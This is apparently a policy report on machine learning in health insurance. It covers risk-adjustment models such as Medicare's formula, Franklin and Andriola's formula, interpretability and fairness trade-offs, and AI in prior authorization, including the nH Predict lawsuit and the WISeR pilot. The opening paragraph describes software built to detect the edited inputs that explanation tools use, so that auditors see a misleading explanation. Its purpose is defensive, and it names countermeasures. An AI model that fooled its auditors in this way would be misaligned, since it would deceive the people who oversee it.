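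LIME and sampled Shapley values rely on edited histories, many of which look unlike any real patient's. A dishonest developer could write software that detects these histories and bases its forecasts for them on harmless inputs such as age, while using other inputs for real members. The explanation would then describe the harmless inputs instead of the ones used for real members. Dhaini and colleagues warn that explanations that change sharply after tiny edits may also be more open to attack. An auditor can limit these risks by committing to a method and baseline before seeing any results and by running the software independently. Measuring errors by group on real members is harder to manipulate because it involves no edited histories.

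Even a faithful explanation may not help a reviewer catch a mistake. Dhaini and colleagues imagine a system that misdiagnoses a woman and a man with identical symptoms. The woman's explanation exposes the error, while the man's highlights relevant symptoms and persuades the doctor to accept the wrong answer. In prior authorization, a list of sensible medical reasons can likewise make a wrong denial look well founded, especially to a reviewer with many cases to get through. The error may also come from something missing from the record, such as treatment at another hospital, which an attribution will not list. In the 2019 study of care management, doctors corrected little of the algorithm's bias. A list of influential codes might not have helped them, since it would have accurately explained a prediction of the wrong outcome.

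An insurer that relies on explanations as a safeguard should test them on its own reviewers. It could mix cases with known errors into their work, show explanations for a random half, and compare how many errors reviewers correct with and without them. If reviewers catch half of the errors without explanations, reliably detecting an improvement to 60% would take nearly 400 erroneous cases in each half. The test should also include correct decisions, because an explanation can persuade a reviewer to overturn a correct decision.

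## Choosing between a simple formula and a more accurate model

A payer needs the explanation methods of the previous section only if people can't follow the model's arithmetic. Medicare uses a formula anyone can follow to pay private health plans, and researchers have built more accurate alternatives. The choice between them depends on how much less accurate the simple formula is, whom the errors hurt, and how plans would respond to a different formula.

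### How Medicare's formula turns diagnoses into dollars

The formula sorts certain diagnosis codes into 115 groups, the Hierarchical Condition Categories. Each category has a weight, and so does each combination of age band and sex. A person's risk score is the sum of the weights that apply to them:

score = weight for age and sex + Σ weights for diagnosis categories

A score of 1.0 represents the average beneficiary. Medicare multiplies the score by a base amount, then adjusts the result for the region and the plan's quality rating. The base amount was $12,963 in 2024, according to *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2026).

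Suppose a 72-year-old woman has diabetes and chronic lung disease, and the weights are 0.40 for her age and sex, 0.17 for diabetes and 0.32 for lung disease. Her score is their sum, 0.89, so the payment before adjustments is 0.89 × $12,963 = $11,537. If an auditor finds that she never had lung disease, the overpayment is 0.32 × $12,963 = $4,148. The auditor needs only her list of diagnoses and the published weights to calculate this. The plan can use the same weights to calculate how much each extra diagnosis adds to the payment.

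The formula ignores a lot of information. Shenfeld and colleagues looked at the formula's largest group of beneficiaries, people aged 65 or older who live at home and have neither Medicaid nor kidney failure. About 47% of them have no diagnosis in any of the 115 categories, so the formula predicts their costs from age and sex alone. On average, it predicts 46% more than these people cost, an overpayment of nearly $1,200 each. It predicts too little for people with diagnoses in seven or more categories.

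Medicare could fix the average error for people with no category by adding a variable to the formula. But that would lower the payments for them and so increase the reward for recording a first diagnosis. The variable also wouldn't distinguish a healthy 70-year-old from one with frequent urinary infections, which don't count toward any category.

### Franklin, a machine-learning alternative

Shenfeld and colleagues built a model, Franklin, to replace the formula. Like the formula, it uses age, sex and diagnosis codes, but it includes nearly all of the codes. It isn't a foundation model, but it does use an embedding, a list of 50 numbers for each code, learned from the other codes that tend to appear with it. The software groups the codes into 250 clusters and measures how close each person's diagnoses come to the center of each cluster. XGBoost, which like LightGBM combines many small decision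 trees, then uses those 250 measurements with age and sex to predict the logarithm of next year's cost.

The team trained and tested Franklin on the claims of 4.2 million people in traditional Medicare, using 2018 diagnoses to predict 2019 costs. The main analysis left out people who died.

| Measure | Medicare's formula | Franklin |
|---|---|---|
| R-squared, logarithm of cost | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| R-squared, dollars | 0.110 | 0.121 |
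| Mean absolute error | $7,409 | $7,223 |
| Share of the cheapest 20% correctly identified | 35% | 60% |
| Share of the costliest 20% correctly identified | 44% | 47% |

Measured in dollars, Franklin's R-squared is about one percentage point higher than that of Medicare's formula, and its average error is 2.5% smaller. Ezekiel Emanuel, one of Franklin's developers, told Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, that "Franklin is three times more accurate." That is true only on a logarithmic scale, where predicting $1,000 for someone who costs $100 is as bad as predicting $100,000 for someone who costs $10,000. The team trained Franklin on that scale, while Medicare fits its formula to dollars.

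Shenfeld and colleagues reply that a few very large bills dominate the dollar measure and hide real progress among everyone else. They have a point. Among the tenth of people with the lowest predicted costs, the middle half of actual costs spanned $437 under Franklin and $1,881 under Medicare's formula. A plan would therefore have less to gain under Franklin from picking the healthiest people in that group. In the tenth with the highest predicted costs, the two ranges were almost the same.

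The team also simulated plans that tend to attract people who cost less than predicted. With weak selection, Franklin cut the resulting overpayment from $110 to $87 per member per year. With strong selection, the overpayment fell from $510 to $427. The study reports this $83 reduction as $99, which seems to be the basis for its upper estimate of $3.25 billion in annual savings. Using $83 would give about $2.7 billion. Either amount is small next to the $38 billion that MedPAC attributes to this kind of selection in 2024.

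Franklin's results by race show how a more accurate model can disadvantage a group. Its R-squared for the logarithm of cost was 0.48 for Black beneficiaries and 0.55 for Hispanic beneficiaries, compared with 0.14 and 0.09 for Medicare's formula. But it put 15.8% of Black and 22.9% of Hispanic beneficiaries in the lowest tenth of predicted cost, compared with 10.1% and 12.2% under the formula. Those shares almost exactly match actual spending, which Shenfeld and colleagues note is lower for these groups at similar levels of clinical risk.

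Reitsma and colleagues' equal-access targets would raise payments for Black and Hispanic beneficiaries, whereas Franklin would probably lower them. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, argues that accuracy always depends on the outcome someone chose to predict. Franklin predicts Medicare's actual spending more accurately. But if a regulator wants to pay for the care people would have had with equal access, a better forecast of actual spending can move payments further from that goal.

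### A more accurate formula that people can still recompute

In *A Novel Machine Learning Algorithm for Creating Risk-Adjusted Payment Formulas*, Andriola, Ellis and colleagues (2024) used machine learning to choose the formula's categories and kept the final calculation a simple sum. Their data were MarketScan claims for 35 million commercially insured people under 65.

Clinicians first grouped about 72,000 diagnosis codes into clinical categories. They scored each category from 0 to 5 on how vague it was or how easily a plan could exploit it, and the main formula excluded those that scored 4 or 5. They also arranged the categories into 218 hierarchies of related conditions. Within a hierarchy, a serious condition overrides a milder one, so a plan gets nothing extra for recording a cough in someone with asthma.

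The software then fits a regression to all the remaining categories. In each hierarchy, it merges the most expensive categories with similar costs into a single payment group. For anyone in that group, it sets the milder conditions in the same hierarchy to zero, refits the regression, and moves on to cheaper conditions. At the end, it removes any group with a negative weight and ensures that the payment for a milder group is never higher than for a more serious one. The table compares the result with the federal categories for individual and small-group plans. The last column covers people with a diagnosis rarer than 1 in 10,000. A negative number means an overpayment.

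| Formula | R-squared | Mean absolute error | Number of weights | Average underpayment, rare diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal categories | 0.428 | $5,227 | 166 | $1,927 |
| New formula | 0.535 | $4,114 | 624 | −$73 |
| New formula, only categories with no gaming concerns | 0.469 | $4,520 | 445 | $610 |
| All categories, simply added up | 0.589 | $3,786 | 2,929 | −$83 |

Protecting the formula against the worst gaming reduced its accuracy very little, since allowing every category back into the hierarchies raised R-squared only from 0.535 to 0.539. Removing every category that raised any concern reduced accuracy much more. The new formula also left out a chapter of codes for factors that influence health, some of which describe social circumstances. Restoring that chapter, along with one on external causes of injury, raised R-squared to 0.568. Andriola and colleagues were reluctant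 to use the social codes because claims record them poorly.

The new formula's clearest gain was for people with very rare diseases. About 3% of people had a diagnosis rarer than one in a million, and their care cost $31,313 on average. The federal categories underpaid for them by $10,354, while the new formula was off by $3,843. MarketScan has no race data, so this study can't test whether the formula is fair to racial groups.

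Andriola and colleagues argue that decision trees do badly on rare conditions and can't capture how several diseases add up in one person. Franklin's small gain among the costliest beneficiaries fits that criticism. Shenfeld and colleagues offer another explanation, that hospital stays cause most high costs and no one can predict them from diagnoses alone. No one has tested the two models on the same people, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

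### Why the R-squared figures don't line up

The two studies predicted different things for different people, so the gap between 0.535 for Andriola's formula and 0.121 for Franklin does not show which is better.

| Study | People | Spending predicted | Baseline R-squared | New model R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin | Medicare, 65 and older | Next year | 0.110 | 0.121 |
| *Incorporating machine learning and social determinants of health indicators* | Privately insured adults | Next year | 0.327 | 0.388 |
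| ReClaim, first test | MarketScan, mostly commercial | Next year | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Andriola's formula | MarketScan, under 65 | Same year, up to $250,000 | 0.428 | 0.535 |

Predicting spending in the same year is much easier than predicting next year's. If someone has a heart attack in March, the diagnosis code helps explain that month's hospital bill. A formula that predicts next year's spending has to estimate the chance of a heart attack before it happens. Capping spending at $250,000 per person also raises R-squared, because it removes the largest errors, which affect R-squared most.

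The year of spending being predicted makes a large difference. The standard formula that Zink and Rose fitted to MarketScan data explained only 12.9% of the next year's spending, while the federal categories in Andriola's study explained 42.8% of same-year spending in the same database. The inputs also differ, since ReClaim used past payments, procedures and drugs, and neither Franklin nor Andriola's formula had any of these. A payer can learn which model is best only by running them all on its own members, with the same inputs and the same year of spending.

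### What plans do once they know the formula

A payment formula based on a perfect forecast could still be a bad one, because a plan that received exactly what each member went on to cost would have no reason to prevent a hospital stay or negotiate a lower price. Risk adjustment works by letting plans keep the difference when care costs less than expected. According to Penn LDI's account of Franklin, a more precise model reduces the reward for gaming but also weakens the incentive for efficient care.

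The problem is worse if past spending is an input. Suppose a formula adds 30 cents to next year's payment for every dollar a plan spends on a member this year. A plan that uses home visits to prevent a $10,000 hospital stay saves that money, but its next payment is $3,000 lower. A plan that pays for an unnecessary $1,000 scan gets $300 back, so it still loses $700 unless its parent company also owns the clinic that did the scan. Shenfeld and colleagues say that adding past use of care or prescriptions to Franklin might improve its forecasts for high-risk people, but warn that it could encourage excess care.

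ReClaim would have this problem if a regulator used it to set payments, because each person's history includes past bills as cost tokens. A plan could make its members' histories more expensive by paying for more care or agreeing to higher prices, though no one has tested how much this would raise the forecast.

Removing the cost tokens would not be enough, because a plan can also influence the tokens recorded for each visit, procedure and drug. Medicare's formula, by contrast, counts a diabetes diagnosis once, whether the person has one visit for it or ten.

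Using diagnosis codes to set payments gives plans a second incentive, to exaggerate diagnoses (upcoding). Shenfeld and colleagues cite an estimate that upcoding already costs Medicare $49 billion a year. The federal formula for individual and small-group plans counts only about 14% of diagnosis codes, and a model that uses nearly all of them gives plans many more to experiment with. Rose (2016) found that a simplified formula chosen by machine learning kept much of the fit of a larger one, and suggested that the simpler formula could make upcoding harder.

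Shenfeld and colleagues argue that Franklin would be harder to exploit because a code's effect depends on the person's other codes and can be negative. That might stop someone with a printed list of weights, but it probably wouldn't stop software. They propose that Medicare publish the model or let plans calculate scores through an online interface. A plan could then add each plausible code to each member's record and see which ones raise the payment. Shenfeld told Penn LDI that an "arms race" between Medicare and insurers "is a real concern, especially in the age of AI." Negative effects also give plans a reason to leave out true diagnoses. Andriola and colleagues ruled out negative weights, and allowing them again did not improve R-squared.

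These objections are much weaker for models that don't set payments. If an insurer uses forecasts only to decide which members a nurse should call, its doctors earn nothing by adding codes, and past spending is a reasonable input as long as it isn't used as a measure of need.

### Interpretable models or validated ones

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for simple models. She argues that people should not use a model they can't understand for a decision that can seriously harm someone, if an interpretable one would do. She also points out that an explanation added after training can't be completely faithful, because a completely faithful explanation would itself be the model, and no one would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a person affected by a decision can't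 tell whether theirs is in the other 10%.

More surprisingly, she claims that an interpretable model is usually good enough. When the data consist of meaningful, structured variables, she writes, complex and simple methods often perform about equally well. Her example from criminal justice is a model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, that predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped her team find and fix errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more.

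Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, agree that current explanation methods are unreliable for decisions about individual patients. But they conclude instead that developers should test models rigorously, including on patients from elsewhere, and that regulators should not require explanations. The 2022 review *To explain or not to explain?* describes a similar view, that clinicians care more about whether a tool works than about how it works.

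*Improving Models to Predict Care Utilization Using Machine Learning* (Kitchen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests Rudin's accuracy claim on medical spending. The study used 2019 records for 350,463 members of Johns Hopkins health plans to predict who would be in the costliest 5% in 2020. It compared XGBoost with logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Both models used the same 251 inputs, including past costs.

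For predicting high-cost members, the AUC was 89.1% for XGBoost and 88.6% for logistic regression. At nearly the same precision (about 70%), XGBoost found 28.2% of the high-cost members and logistic regression found 24.9%. In a plan with 100,000 members, 5,000 of them high-cost, XGBoost would find 1,410 of the high-cost members and logistic regression would find 1,245. For predicting hospital stays, the AUC differed by less than a point, and logistic regression had a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

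Rudin's claim therefore holds up fairly well for flags, though 165 more people is a real benefit if each gets useful help. The inputs explain part of the result. They came from the Adjusted Clinical Group System, a set of clinical groupings that Johns Hopkins researchers have refined for years and the university sells. Experts had therefore already done much of the work that a complex model would otherwise do. Kitchen and colleagues say the fairness of these models still needs testing, and nearly half the members had no recorded race or ethnicity.

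Rudin's claim looks weaker for dollar forecasts. Machine learning raised R-squared by 6 points among privately insured adults, and ReClaim beat LightGBM by 9, although ReClaim had more data and more inputs. But Andriola's formula, which is still a sum, beat the federal categories by nearly 11 points. Nobody seems to have compared ReClaim with a carefully built additive formula on the same people, which would be the fairest test of Rudin's claim for foundation models.

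Rudin suggests that people can keep about seven things in mind at once. Andriola's formula has 624 weights and even Medicare's has more than 115, so no one can grasp either as a whole. They are interpretable in the sense that anyone can check a single payment, see which diagnosis caused it, and dispute that diagnosis. Logistic regression with 251 inputs is interpretable in the same way.

Ghassemi and colleagues' argument is strong for predicting spending because the predictions are unusually easy to validate. Within about a year, an insurer knows what every member cost and can measure the errors for each group. But this test can't show whether cost is the right target, which was the problem Obermeyer and colleagues found. It also uses claims from before the new formula took effect, when plans had no reason to exploit it. For payments, validation needs to continue every year, and auditors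 can more easily find which codes caused a sudden rise if they can recompute the formula.

### When a simpler rule is worse for everyone

*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proves that simplicity can make a rule less fair, though many people expect simple rules to be fairer because they are easier to inspect. The theorem applies to choosing people for a limited number of places, such as those in a care program.

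Suppose an insurer has 30 places in a home-monitoring program. The program saves $10,000 for each member with a reliable internet connection and $2,000 for each member without one. Of 100 city members, 60 have a connection, and of 100 rural members, 30 do. The table shows the expected results of four ways to fill the places, with ties broken at random.

| Rule | Average saving per participant | Share of places for rural members |
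|---|---|---|
| Ignore both connection and location | $5,600 | 50% |
| Use location only | $6,800 | 0% |
| Use connection only | $10,000 | 33% |
| Take rural members with a connection first | $10,000 | 100% |

The first rule is the simplest, but the last does better on both savings and the rural share. By the theorem, every simple rule that meets its assumptions can be improved in this way. The improved rule does at least as well on both measures for any number of places, and strictly better on both for some number of places.

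The third rule uses the relevant information and ignores location. It saves the most money possible but gives rural members a smaller share than the simplest rule does. Under the theorem, more detail makes it possible to improve both measures at once but doesn't guarantee it. In this example, improving both also requires the insurer to favor rural members openly, which the law may not allow for some groups.

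The proof depends on several assumptions:

- A person's value to the program, f(x), depends only on their features x and not on their group. Here, a connection is worth the same in the city and the country.
- The disadvantaged group D is less common at higher values. If μ(x, A) is the share of the population with features x in the advantaged group A, then whenever f(x) > f(x′), μ(x, A) / μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A) / μ(x′, D). In the example, the ratio is 60/30 = 2 with a connection and 40/70 = 0.57 without one.
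- A simple rule sorts people into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the rest, as a short decision tree does. Everyone in a cell gets the cell's average value, and at least one cell mixes people with different values.
- No two different sets of people have the same average value by coincidence.

Under these conditions, some cell always contains either members of the disadvantaged group who are better than the cell's average or members of the advantaged group who are worse. Moving those disadvantaged members up the list, or those advantaged members down, improves both measures. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that at least one of these moves is always possible.

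Their second theorem concerns the second row of the table. An insurer that can see who has a connection gains nothing by also looking at location. Once it stops collecting data on connections, the average saving is $6,800 for city members and $4,400 for rural ones, so an insurer that cares only about savings has a reason to exclude rural members. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in a field experiment on hiring. After some places barred employers from asking about criminal records, racial gaps in callbacks grew, perhaps because employers used race as a substitute for the missing information.

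The second assumption often fails in health care. In the 2019 study of care management, Black patients were sicker than White patients, so they made up a larger share of patients at high levels of need than at low levels. The assumption is more plausible if the program values people by recorded spending, because poor access to care can reduce spending on disadvantaged patients. But a gain in "efficiency" then only means finding people with larger bills.

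The theorem doesn't apply directly to Medicare payments either, because a payment formula sets an amount for everyone instead of filling a fixed number of places, and it adds weights instead of averaging within cells. The closest match is the 47% of people with no category, because those of the same age and sex all get the same forecast. Franklin separates these people more finely, and as a result more Black and Hispanic beneficiaries get the lowest forecasts.

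### Which conflicts a payer can avoid

Some of the conflicts are mathematical, so more data won't remove them. When base rates differ, an imperfect flag can't have equal precision and equal error rates in every group. Under Kleinberg and Mullainathan's assumptions, a more complex rule can always improve on both the efficiency and the equity of a simple selection rule. The payer needs to check whether the assumptions behind each result describe its own decision.

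The accuracy lost by using an interpretable model ranges from half a point of AUC for high-cost flags to several points of R-squared for dollar forecasts. In the payment formulas tested so far, meeting a group fairness target lowered R-squared by half a percentage point or less. Better categories or better data can change these losses, so a payer should measure them before assuming that interpretability or fairness requires giving up accuracy.

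The conflicts over past spending and coding come from incentives, because plans supply the data that determine their own payments. These conflicts would remain even if a model were accurate, fair and easy to understand. The remedies are to limit which inputs count and audit the records, and both are easier with a formula like Medicare's or Andriola's.

For payments, a foundation model may be most useful as a benchmark. Rudin accepts that black boxes can help by showing what level of accuracy is possible. A regulator could run the model alongside the official formula, look for groups whose costs the model predicts much better than the formula does, and ask clinicians whether a new category would capture the difference. Plans would still be paid by a formula they can check, and a cost token would never affect what they receive.

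## Rules and experience with AI in coverage decisions

Prior authorization affects patients more directly than a payment formula, which affects them through what their health plan does with the money. An insurer that wrongly refuses a request can delay or prevent treatment. Insurers already use AI for prior authorization, but little is public about how the software works. The companies behind the best-known tools, including UnitedHealth's nH Predict and the software in Medicare's WISeR pilot, have not disclosed the tools' architecture, so there is no basis for calling them foundation models.

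### One request, from submission to appeal

In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers 13 services in traditional Medicare, the government-run program, which had seldom required advance approval. One technology company reviews requests in each state. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who gets one of these services, a spinal injection for back pain, every three months. In February, he traveled two and a half hours to the clinic and learned that he now needed approval first, so he went back about a month later.

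To request an injection like Curry's, clinic staff enter the codes for the procedure and diagnosis and attach visit notes, scans and a record of earlier treatments. They can send the request to the company or to the regional contractor that processes Medicare claims, which forwards it to the company. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the company first checks that the service, the clinic and the patient fall within the pilot.

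The company then compares the records with Medicare's existing coverage criteria. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* states that the aim is to approve requests automatically wherever possible. A clinician must review any refusal, which CMS calls a non-affirmation. The company normally has three days to answer, or two if a delay could seriously endanger the patient. The clinic also needs a tracking number for its bill, which Medicare's computers can take 24 to 36 hours to create.

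After a refusal, the clinic can resubmit the request as often as it likes and ask for its doctor to speak with the company's reviewer. The patient can't appeal yet, because Medicare hasn't denied a claim. To get a decision on a claim, the clinic has to warn the patient in writing that Medicare may not pay, give the injection anyway and submit the bill. If the contractor denies the claim, the ordinary appeals process opens, as the National Law Review explains. Many patients won't risk a large bill to get an appeal, so appeal statistics will leave out some wrong refusals.

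A clinic can also skip prior authorization. In that case, a clinician at the company reviews the claim after treatment and before Medicare pays.

A model could act at nearly every step. The table shows possible uses, since the companies have not published which ones they adopted.

| Step | What a model could do | What a mistake could do |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the request | Summarize the visit, choose codes, draft the request | Leave out a treatment the patient has already tried |
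| Checking and sorting | Match the service and patient to the rules, order the queue | Delay a valid request |
| Comparing records with criteria | Find evidence, recommend or issue an approval | Approve care that doesn't qualify, or mark a valid request as doubtful |
| Clinician's review | Show a recommendation and the passages behind it | Persuade the reviewer to refuse valid care |
| Decision letter | Pick a standard reason and draft the text | Give a reason that played no part in the decision |
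| Resubmission or appeal | Draft the clinic's argument, check the new documents | Repeat the original error |

### What insurers report using

The widest survey, by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the organization of state insurance regulators, covered 93 insurers in 16 states. Of these, 84% said they used AI or machine learning, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). That figure covers many tasks, including disease management programs, so the share using AI for prior authorization may be lower.

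The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* gives narrower figures from a national survey. About three in four plans in the individual and group markets reported using AI for approvals, and 8% to 12% used it to support denials. Neither set of figures is broken down by type of model, and a small decision tree and a large Transformer would both count as machine learning.

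### nH Predict and care after a hospital stay

The best-known lawsuit concerns Medicare Advantage, the private plans that Medicare pays through risk adjustment. In November 2023, the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company used a tool called nH Predict to cut off payment for nursing home care that doctors considered necessary. The tool estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital by comparing them with earlier patients.

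The complaint says that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, and calls this a 90% error rate. It also says that only about 0.2% of members appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The reversals would be good evidence that some denials were wrong, but weak evidence about the 9,980 denials that were not appealed, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

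UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It says the tool helps caregivers plan what a patient may need, and that coverage follows Medicare's criteria. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue, without deciding whether the tool was accurate. KFF reported in May 2026 that lawsuits over claims algorithms were still moving through the courts.

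A tool of this kind could also be trained on misleading labels. If earlier patients went home because their insurer stopped paying, a model trained on their stays would partly learn to predict when insurers stop paying, which may be well before a patient has recovered.

In October 2024, the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported on denials at UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The staff wrote that the data suggested insurers were "intentionally targeting a costly but critical area of medicine," as quoted on the legal site Mondaq. UnitedHealth responded that the report misrepresented its practices and ignored Medicare criteria that call for closer scrutiny of this care.

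The doubling reflects a real change in decisions, but it doesn't establish the cause. UnitedHealthcare was automating more of its reviews in those years, but the mix of requests may also have changed. To isolate a tool's effect, an investigator would need to compare reviewers' decisions on similar requests with and without it.

### Delays and denials in the WISeR pilot

More is known about WISeR because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records in March 2026. EFF published about 1,000 pages in September. In October, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced over 800 more. One request had gone unanswered for 83 days. One provider in Ohio reported waiting more than a month and a half for a tracking number, and others described patients waiting in severe pain.

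The October release includes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies between January and March. The table summarizes the letters as Hanson describes them in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*.

| Company | Problem CMS described | Company's written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
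| Zyter, Arizona | No prior authorization decision letters sent to providers or patients | Cited a compressed start, and said the faults were technical and did not affect clinical review |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of denials | None in the release |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal not working after a one-month extension | None in the release |

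Innovaccer warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. The company planned to approve every request until the software was ready. Ohio's early approval rate is therefore weak evidence of how well Innovaccer's model works.

Most of these failures involved portals, letters and tracking numbers. They harmed patients by delaying care, but they do not show that a model judged medical need badly. The denial figures are more relevant to how well the models judged need. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved.

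In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved on first submission, and the share rose to 84% after physicians at the contractor, Cohere Health, reviewed them. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports these figures from Washington Post Intelligence. More than half of the requests that failed at first (22 of every 38) were therefore later approved. The physicians may have corrected the software's mistakes, or clinics may have supplied missing documents. The published figures don't show how often each happened, although only the software's mistakes would count against the model.

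Medicare Advantage plans fully or partly approved more than 92% of requests in 2024. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS Innovation Center, said he expected some difference, particularly at the start. CMS also chose WISeR's services for their history of waste and fraud, so more WISeR requests than Medicare Advantage requests may deserve refusal.

A survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State found that procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. called excessive delays unacceptable and promised to work with Senator Maria Cantwell to fix them, according to RISE's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays, higher costs*. Hanson notes that the CMS letters do not establish that patients lost necessary care.

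Almost nothing about the models is public. Virtix Health tells providers only that its "AI-enabled technology" helps match requests to CMS criteria and does not issue denials. EFF asked CMS for any tests of accuracy, bias or invented facts, but EFF's September account of the records describes none.

### How the companies earn money from denials

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes how CMS pays a company for each refusal that stands after resubmission and appeal. CMS starts with average Medicare spending on the service in the region, then applies a discount, the company's percentage share and an adjustment for accuracy and speed. The American Hospital Association puts the share at 10% to 20%, according to HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers. The hospital association argues that the arrangement rewards companies for denying appropriate care. An executive at Humata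 Health, the contractor in Oklahoma, told HFMA that the companies had no say in the payment model.

CMS replies that it audits decisions, takes back the payment when a claim wins on appeal, and can remove a company that makes many errors. A company also bears the cost of every resubmission but receives at most one payment per patient for a service. The quality adjustment looks weaker, since EFF found in CMS's reporting guide that low scores cut payments by only 5% to 10%.

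Suppose a company's share is 15% of a $5,000 service, or $750 per refusal, ignoring the discount and the company's costs. With 1,000 correct refusals, it earns $750,000. If it adds 100 wrong refusals that nobody overturns, and the errors trigger a 10% cut, it earns 1,100 × $675 = $742,500, slightly less than it would without them. With 200 wrong refusals and the same cut, it earns $810,000. The cut therefore discourages a small number of errors but not a large number. CMS has to rely on appeals, audits and the threat of removal to prevent the worst behavior, and appeals are a weak check if few patients reach them.

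Congress has not settled whether WISeR will continue. In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, decided in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the notice creating WISeR was a rule that CMS had to submit to Congress. A Senate motion to take up a repeal failed 46–50 in July. The House Appropriations Committee approved a ban on funding the pilot, but Congress instead passed a stopgap spending law that kept the pilot running. That law expires on December 11, 2026.

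### Federal rules on decisions, reasons and bias

WISeR's rules apply only to the pilot. For Medicare Advantage, 2023 regulations and 2024 guidance bar plans from deciding medical necessity with software that ignores a patient's individual circumstances. A health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. The guidance allows plans to use software to predict how long a patient will need care, as nH Predict does, but they may not end payment based on that prediction alone.

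In 2024, CMS proposed a rule on bias and discrimination in Medicare Advantage plans' use of AI, but the Trump administration did not finalize it. Another 2024 rule came closer to requiring a fairness measure. It required plans to publish a yearly comparison of prior authorization results between members with low incomes or disabilities and other members, which amounts to a rough test of demographic parity. CMS proposed ending that requirement in November 2025.

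Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools," with or without AI. Since May 2025, the rule has required organizations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure these traits and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. Most claims models use age and sex, so this duty covers most of them. But a search for tools that use race would have missed the care management software in the 2019 study, because it had no race input. The general ban would still apply to such software, although the rule does not specify a fairness measure or a maximum gap.

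Employer plans follow the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), which requires "full and fair" review of claims. KFF notes that no guidance explains what this means for AI, but the existing claims regulation contains useful standards. A denial notice must give specific reasons and cite the plan's terms, and for a medical necessity denial it must explain the clinical judgment or offer to do so free of charge. Plans must treat similarly situated people consistently, and whoever decides an appeal may not defer to the first denial. An insurer that gave the same model's recommendation to the initial and appeal reviewers would risk violating that last requirement.

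The Labor Department has enforced these rules against automation at least once. It accused a large claims administrator of denying claims in bulk without judging medical necessity in each case. The settlement included a fund for the affected patients. The system may not have used AI, so the case suggests that administrators must examine each claim regardless of how advanced their software is.

Medicaid rules require "an individual" with suitable expertise to make denials at managed care plans but do not mention AI. Another 2024 federal rule, which POZ describes, gives insurers 72 hours for certain urgent decisions and seven days for others. Starting in 2026, the plans it covers must also give a specific reason for refusing a request.

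One such reason in CMS's *WISeR Prior Authorization Reason Codes and Statements* (2026), for an implanted nerve stimulator, is that the documents don't show that conservative treatments were tried and failed. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but it describes the coverage rule, not the software. If the model missed a note about physical therapy, the letter would give the same reason as if the patient had never had the therapy.

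### State laws and the dispute over preemption

States have written most of the rules that mention AI. Many require a licensed professional to make or approve a denial. In Illinois, only a "clinical peer" may refuse care as medically unnecessary. Other laws cover disclosure, inspection and discrimination. Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect an automated review system at any time, and California requires periodic checks of accuracy and reliability.

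*States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes the laws passed this year. Starting in January 2027, Utah will require insurers to tell regulators, providers and members whether they use AI to review requests, and Georgia will require a licensed provider to approve denials. Utah's law also requires clinicians to reach a judgment independent of the AI's recommendation. Maryland's law, which took effect in June, requires quarterly reports on denials, including whether software played a part. Washington requires insurers to report how many requests they denied with the help of AI. According to KFF, Washington's law also requires fair and equitable use.

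As written, Alabama's law, in force since October, goes furthest. Silverboard and colleagues summarize it as requiring insurers to certify each year that their AI does not discriminate against groups of subscribers and does not rely on group datasets. The second requirement is more workable if it means that each decision must depend on the individual patient's facts. Taken literally, it would rule out any model trained on other people's claims, which includes every foundation model. Under either reading, an insurer needs data on groups to show that it doesn't discriminate against them.

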